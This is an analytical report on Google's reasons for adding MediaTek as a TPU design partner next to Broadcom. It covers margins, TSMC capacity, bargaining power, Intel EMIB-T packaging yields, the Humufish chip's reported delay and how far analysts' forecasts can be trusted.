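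## What prices, capacity and outside estimates show about Google's motives

Google has not explained why it added a second design partner. The March 2025 report suggested MediaTek's lower price and close ties to TSMC as reasons. Published figures on margins and capacity can indicate whether those reasons are plausible, but can't establish Google's motives.

### Whether MediaTek is cheaper

A turnkey partner's gross margin, m, is the share of the price left after it has paid for wafers, memory, packaging and testing, so price = cost / (1 − m). Suppose a TPU costs $6,000 to make. At a 50% margin the partner charges $12,000, and at 40% it charges $10,000, a sixth less. These figures are assumptions, because neither Broadcom nor MediaTek publishes its margin on TPU work.

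MediaTek's 46% gross margin for the first half of 2026 doesn't show what it earns on accelerators, because the figure covers the whole company and predates its first accelerator shipments. Its July forecast doesn't narrow down the accelerator margin much either. MediaTek aimed for a full-year company margin of 44.5% to 47.5%, with accelerators bringing in about a tenth of revenue. If everything else earned 46%, accelerators could have earned as little as about 30% without pushing the company below that range.

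MediaTek's executives promise that the accelerators will raise its operating margin, which accounts for engineers and other overheads, but they make no such promise about gross margin. A project can raise the first while lowering the second. For example, a quarter like MediaTek's first of 2026 would have NT$150 billion of revenue, a gross margin of 46% and an operating margin of 15%. Adding NT$80 billion of accelerator sales at an assumed gross margin of 30%, along with NT$8 billion of overheads, would lower the company's gross margin to 40% but raise its operating margin to almost 17%, because overheads would grow much more slowly than sales. The promise therefore implies only that the project earns more than about 15% after its own overheads, which is little evidence of the price Google pays.

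Reuters' summary of the March 2025 report gave no figure for MediaTek's discount. Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because Google reportedly does more of the design on the MediaTek project and pays its own engineers for that work. If the extra work cost $500 million, it would add $500 to each of a million chips, offsetting a quarter of the $2,000 saving in the example. It would offset the whole saving if Google made only 250,000 chips.

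How Google buys the parts could affect the price it pays more than which partner it chooses. Tsai said in February 2026 that memory had reached half the cost of an AI accelerator, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek CEO Flags Memory as One of XPU Bottlenecks* (2026). In the example, that is $3,000. If Google bought the memory itself and the more expensive partner kept its 50% margin on the rest, Google would pay $3,000 for memory and $6,000 to the partner. The $9,000 total is less than the cheaper partner's price for the complete chip. But the more expensive partner's profit would halve, so it would probably ask for a higher margin on the rest.

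Google does seem to be trying something similar with wafers. Wallstreetcn's *Will Google's New TPU Orders Flow to Intel?* (2026) reports analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's claim that Google wants to buy wafers for a later TPU directly from TSMC to avoid MediaTek's mark-up. If Kuo is right, this is the best evidence that cost matters to Google, because Google would be putting the same pressure on MediaTek that it reportedly put on Broadcom. It would also suggest that MediaTek's mark-up is large enough to be worth avoiding.

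Google could pay less for a given amount of computing even if each new generation of chip costs more. When Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs said in April that the second project's price looked much higher than the first's, Tsai agreed that a bigger and more powerful chip would cost more. The cost of a given amount of computing is the relevant measure for Google, but there are no public figures for comparing MediaTek and Broadcom on it.

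### What close ties to TSMC could bring

TSMC also makes Broadcom's TPUs, so MediaTek's relationship with TSMC matters only if it brings lower prices, faster work or more capacity. TSMC does not publish what each customer pays, so outsiders cannot check whether MediaTek gets lower prices.

The case for speed as a motive is a little better. MediaTek was one of the first companies to finish a design for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and it has since launched a phone processor made on it. On the April call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley described the second accelerator as a 2-nanometre project. MediaTek's engineers could apply what they learned from the phone chip, though Broadcom also has long experience with TSMC's newest processes.

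Capacity is the strongest of the three arguments. *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* (Kuo, 2026) ranks MediaTek as TSMC's third-largest customer for advanced processes in 2025. Kuo argues that this size makes MediaTek a useful buffer. If Google cut its orders, MediaTek could use some of the wafers for phone chips, so reserving them would be less risky for TSMC. Broadcom could also move wafers between customers, but many of them buy AI chips, and their demand might fall at the same time as Google's.

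MediaTek's statements broadly support this argument. In February it said that it had secured the capacity its data centre business needed and would divide supply among its products according to overall profitability. Tsai added that the company had "certain flexibility" to move supply between them. Its phone revenue fell 15% year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and 20% in the second, so it probably had wafers to spare. Hass Liu of Bank of America made this point in April and asked what MediaTek would do in 2027 if TSMC supplied only 80% of what it wanted. Tsai expected a "fair share" of supply, and Ku declined to say which products would come first. Neither confirmed that MediaTek had already moved wafers from phone chips to accelerators.

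MediaTek's forecasts also suggest that supply had been limiting its sales. When it raised its outlook in October, it cited more available capacity as well as stronger demand (Liu, 2026, *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*).

The phone slump of 2026 can't be why Google chose MediaTek, because Google had made that choice by early 2025, and MediaTek's phone business then had a record year. Google could have foreseen the value of MediaTek's size, but it probably didn't foresee that MediaTek would have spare wafers.

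More wafers also don't help if nobody can package the chips. TSMC's CoWoS lines are sold out through 2027, according to *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026). A good relationship with TSMC may secure a larger share of that capacity, but a customer that needs far more has to look elsewhere.

### Bargaining power and a second source

Google could benefit from a second partner even if it kept most of its orders with Broadcom. When Broadcom was the only partner, the main limit on its price was what it would cost Google to do the work itself, an option executives reportedly considered after the price dispute in 2023. A working alternative lowers the maximum Broadcom can charge.

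In the earlier example, suppose Google buys four million chips and MediaTek supplies one million of them at $10,000 instead of $12,000. Google saves $2 billion. If Broadcom responds to the competition by cutting its price by $1,000 on each of the other three million, Google saves another $3 billion. MediaTek's effect on Broadcom's price can therefore save Google more than MediaTek's own discount.

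This would explain why Google kept Broadcom and signed an agreement with it through 2031. A company interested only in the lowest price would have less reason to commit for so long. But bargaining is also a way to cut costs, so evidence for a bargaining motive doesn't count against a cost-cutting one.

Google also appears to be looking beyond MediaTek and Broadcom. *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Morgan Stanley described another TPU, Frozen V2, and named Marvell as a possible partner. The bank expected early production in 2027 and full production by 2028. In June, Liu (2026) wrote in *Google's TPU diversification challenges MediaTek and other ASIC partners* that Google reportedly planned to use Intel for packaging and Samsung for some wafers. Those plans address Google's dependence on TSMC, which MediaTek cannot fix.

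The same competition puts MediaTek at risk. Its shares fell 7.1% on September 29, 2026, after rumours that Broadcom or Marvell would take some of its eighth- and ninth-generation TPU orders, according to SETN's *Google TPU大單飛了？*. A month later MediaTek forecast about $16 billion in 2027 from its first project, which makes a large loss of eighth-generation orders unlikely.

MediaTek expects to finish a faster SerDes in the second half of 2027, which could let it compete with Broadcom for the tenth-generation TPU (v10), according to a Commercial Times report relayed by TrendForce (2026). The same article cites GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu, who says a MediaTek chip called Icefish is the only officially confirmed v10 project. Both claims could be right if Google again divides a generation into several chips.

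### The second project

Press and analysts identify MediaTek's second accelerator as a ninth-generation TPU called Humufish, which some earlier reports called the v8e. According to Wccftech's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 “Triggerfish”*, Google designs the main compute die itself, while MediaTek handles the input/output and back-end design (the physical layout). TSMC would still make the silicon, and Intel would package it.

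Later reports describe a larger role for MediaTek. They describe a chip with a Core A, a Core B and an input/output section, and assign the last two to MediaTek. If Core B does arithmetic, MediaTek would be designing some of the computing hardware for the first time, but none of these reports explains what Core B does.

Kuo calls the arrangement "semi-COT", meaning that Google takes over only part of the work. He also says that TSMC would prefer MediaTek to order the wafers for the main compute die, even though Google designs it. If MediaTek orders them, it could earn a mark-up on silicon it did not design, the cost Google is reportedly trying to avoid.

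The change in packaging from CoWoS to EMIB-T is easier to explain. CoWoS puts a large sheet under all the dies, while EMIB-T sets small silicon bridges into the package base only where two dies need a fast connection. 龙's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装* relays an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says the small bridges waste less of each round wafer than large rectangular sheets do and let the package grow beyond the size limit of a single sheet. Power also passes straight up through the bridges, which suits newer kinds of HBM. SemiAnalysis expects a clear saving but gives no percentage.

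The savings depend on yield, the share of packages that work. Kuo put EMIB-T's yield in validation tests at 90% in May, and Wallstreetcn reports that mass production requires 98%. James reports that Google has booked more than three million chips at Intel for 2028. Producing three million working chips would mean about 330,000 failed packages at a 90% yield and about 61,000 at 98%. If each failure wasted $6,000 of parts, each working chip would cost roughly $540 more at the lower yield than at the higher one.

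SemiAnalysis saw severe warping in a very large test package that Intel displayed, 240 millimetres on each side. Results from smaller packages may therefore not carry over to larger ones, though nothing suggests that Humufish will be anywhere near that size.

MediaTek has been consistently positive about Intel's EMIB packaging. On its July earnings call it said the yield was already very good, according to Liu (2026), in *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp*. It also told a Goldman Sachs conference that its next-generation programme was using only EMIB-T, according to Wccftech's *MediaTek Says Intel & TSMC Are Crucial Partners For Packaging*. SemiAnalysis sees CoWoS as Google's fallback, but MediaTek's statement suggests that no CoWoS version of this chip is ready, and CoWoS is in short supply. In November MediaTek hired Navid Shahriari, a former Intel executive with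 long packaging experience, according to SETN's *聯發科強攻AI先進封裝！重金挖角英特爾退休老將 出任資深副總*.

Triggerfish is reportedly a separate ninth-generation chip, also built with MediaTek. Wccftech reports that it combines a general-purpose processor and a compute die in one package, for AI agents that switch often between running a model and running ordinary software. It would use HBM4E, a newer memory than the HBM4 planned for Humufish. MediaTek has not described such a chip, so it is unclear whether its forecasts for the second project include Triggerfish.

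### The reported delay

In mid-October 2026, Pu reported that design changes and low yields in the package base had delayed Core A by about three weeks. *供应链调查：谷歌TPU v9进度略有延迟* (格隆汇, 2026) reported that MediaTek would have to revise its own parts to match. *MediaTek's Google TPU v9 faces potential delay over glass substrate yields* (Liu, 2026) also described reports of a redesign. On October 30, MediaTek replied that the project was on schedule.

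| Date in 2026 | Source | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 | MediaTek | Revenue from 2028 |
| April 30 | MediaTek | Mass production starts by the end of 2027 |
| May 3 | Kuo | A TPU for the second half of 2027 |
| July 31 | MediaTek | High-volume production in 2028 |
| October 14 | Pu, relayed by 格隆汇 | First shipments perhaps in the first quarter of 2028 |
| October 30 | Reuters, reporting Tsai | High-volume production in the first quarter of 2028 |

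Pu and MediaTek disagree much less than the headlines suggest. Both give the first quarter of 2028, which Pu called a possible delay and MediaTek called on track. The start of production may have slipped by up to three months from the April target. It may also not have slipped, because a factory can start mass production in December and reach high volume the next quarter.

Tape-out appears to have slipped slightly. MediaTek told the Goldman Sachs conference that it was aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, and Pu now expects January 2027, a difference that a three-week delay could explain. The greater risk is still ahead, because neither company can know how well the complete chip works until samples come back from the factory.

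### What analysts' models can show

Several of these reports may rest on the same few conversations. EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relays a Commercial Times story that cites institutional investors and gives the same three-week delay and January tape-out as Pu. The investors may have read Pu's note. Details also change as outlets repeat them. 格隆汇 reports that Pu expects mass production in the second quarter of 2027, while EconoTimes places only the production design's tape-out in that quarter. The EconoTimes version makes more sense, since a chip in mass production by June would not normally take until the next year to ship. 格隆汇 also ends its summary by calling Marvell's position with Google secure, though the context suggests Pu meant MediaTek's.

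Revenue forecasts have a similar weakness. In August, analysts on average expected MediaTek's AI chips to bring in NT$69.9 billion (about $2.2 billion) in 2026, according to S&P Global. That was just above the company's own guidance at the time, so the forecast was hardly an independent check on that guidance.

Analysts' revenue forecasts for 2028 averaged NT$1.4 trillion, or about $44 billion. If all of it came from the three million chips that Google has reportedly booked for packaging, each would sell for a little under $15,000. The price would be lower if MediaTek had other AI chip revenue that year, as it probably will, or if Google's booking were larger. The forecasts and the reported order are roughly compatible, but that doesn't confirm either, because the analysts may have used the same order to build their forecasts.

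Supply-chain interviews are most useful for facts that suppliers can see, such as orders, yields and delivery dates. A packaging supplier may know how many units Google has booked, but it has little way of knowing whether Google wanted a lower price, more capacity or a stronger position with Broadcom. Google's purchases are better evidence of its motives than the analysts' explanations. Its long agreement with Broadcom and its reported interest in Marvell, Intel and Samsung are consistent with trying to avoid dependence on any one supplier, including MediaTek.
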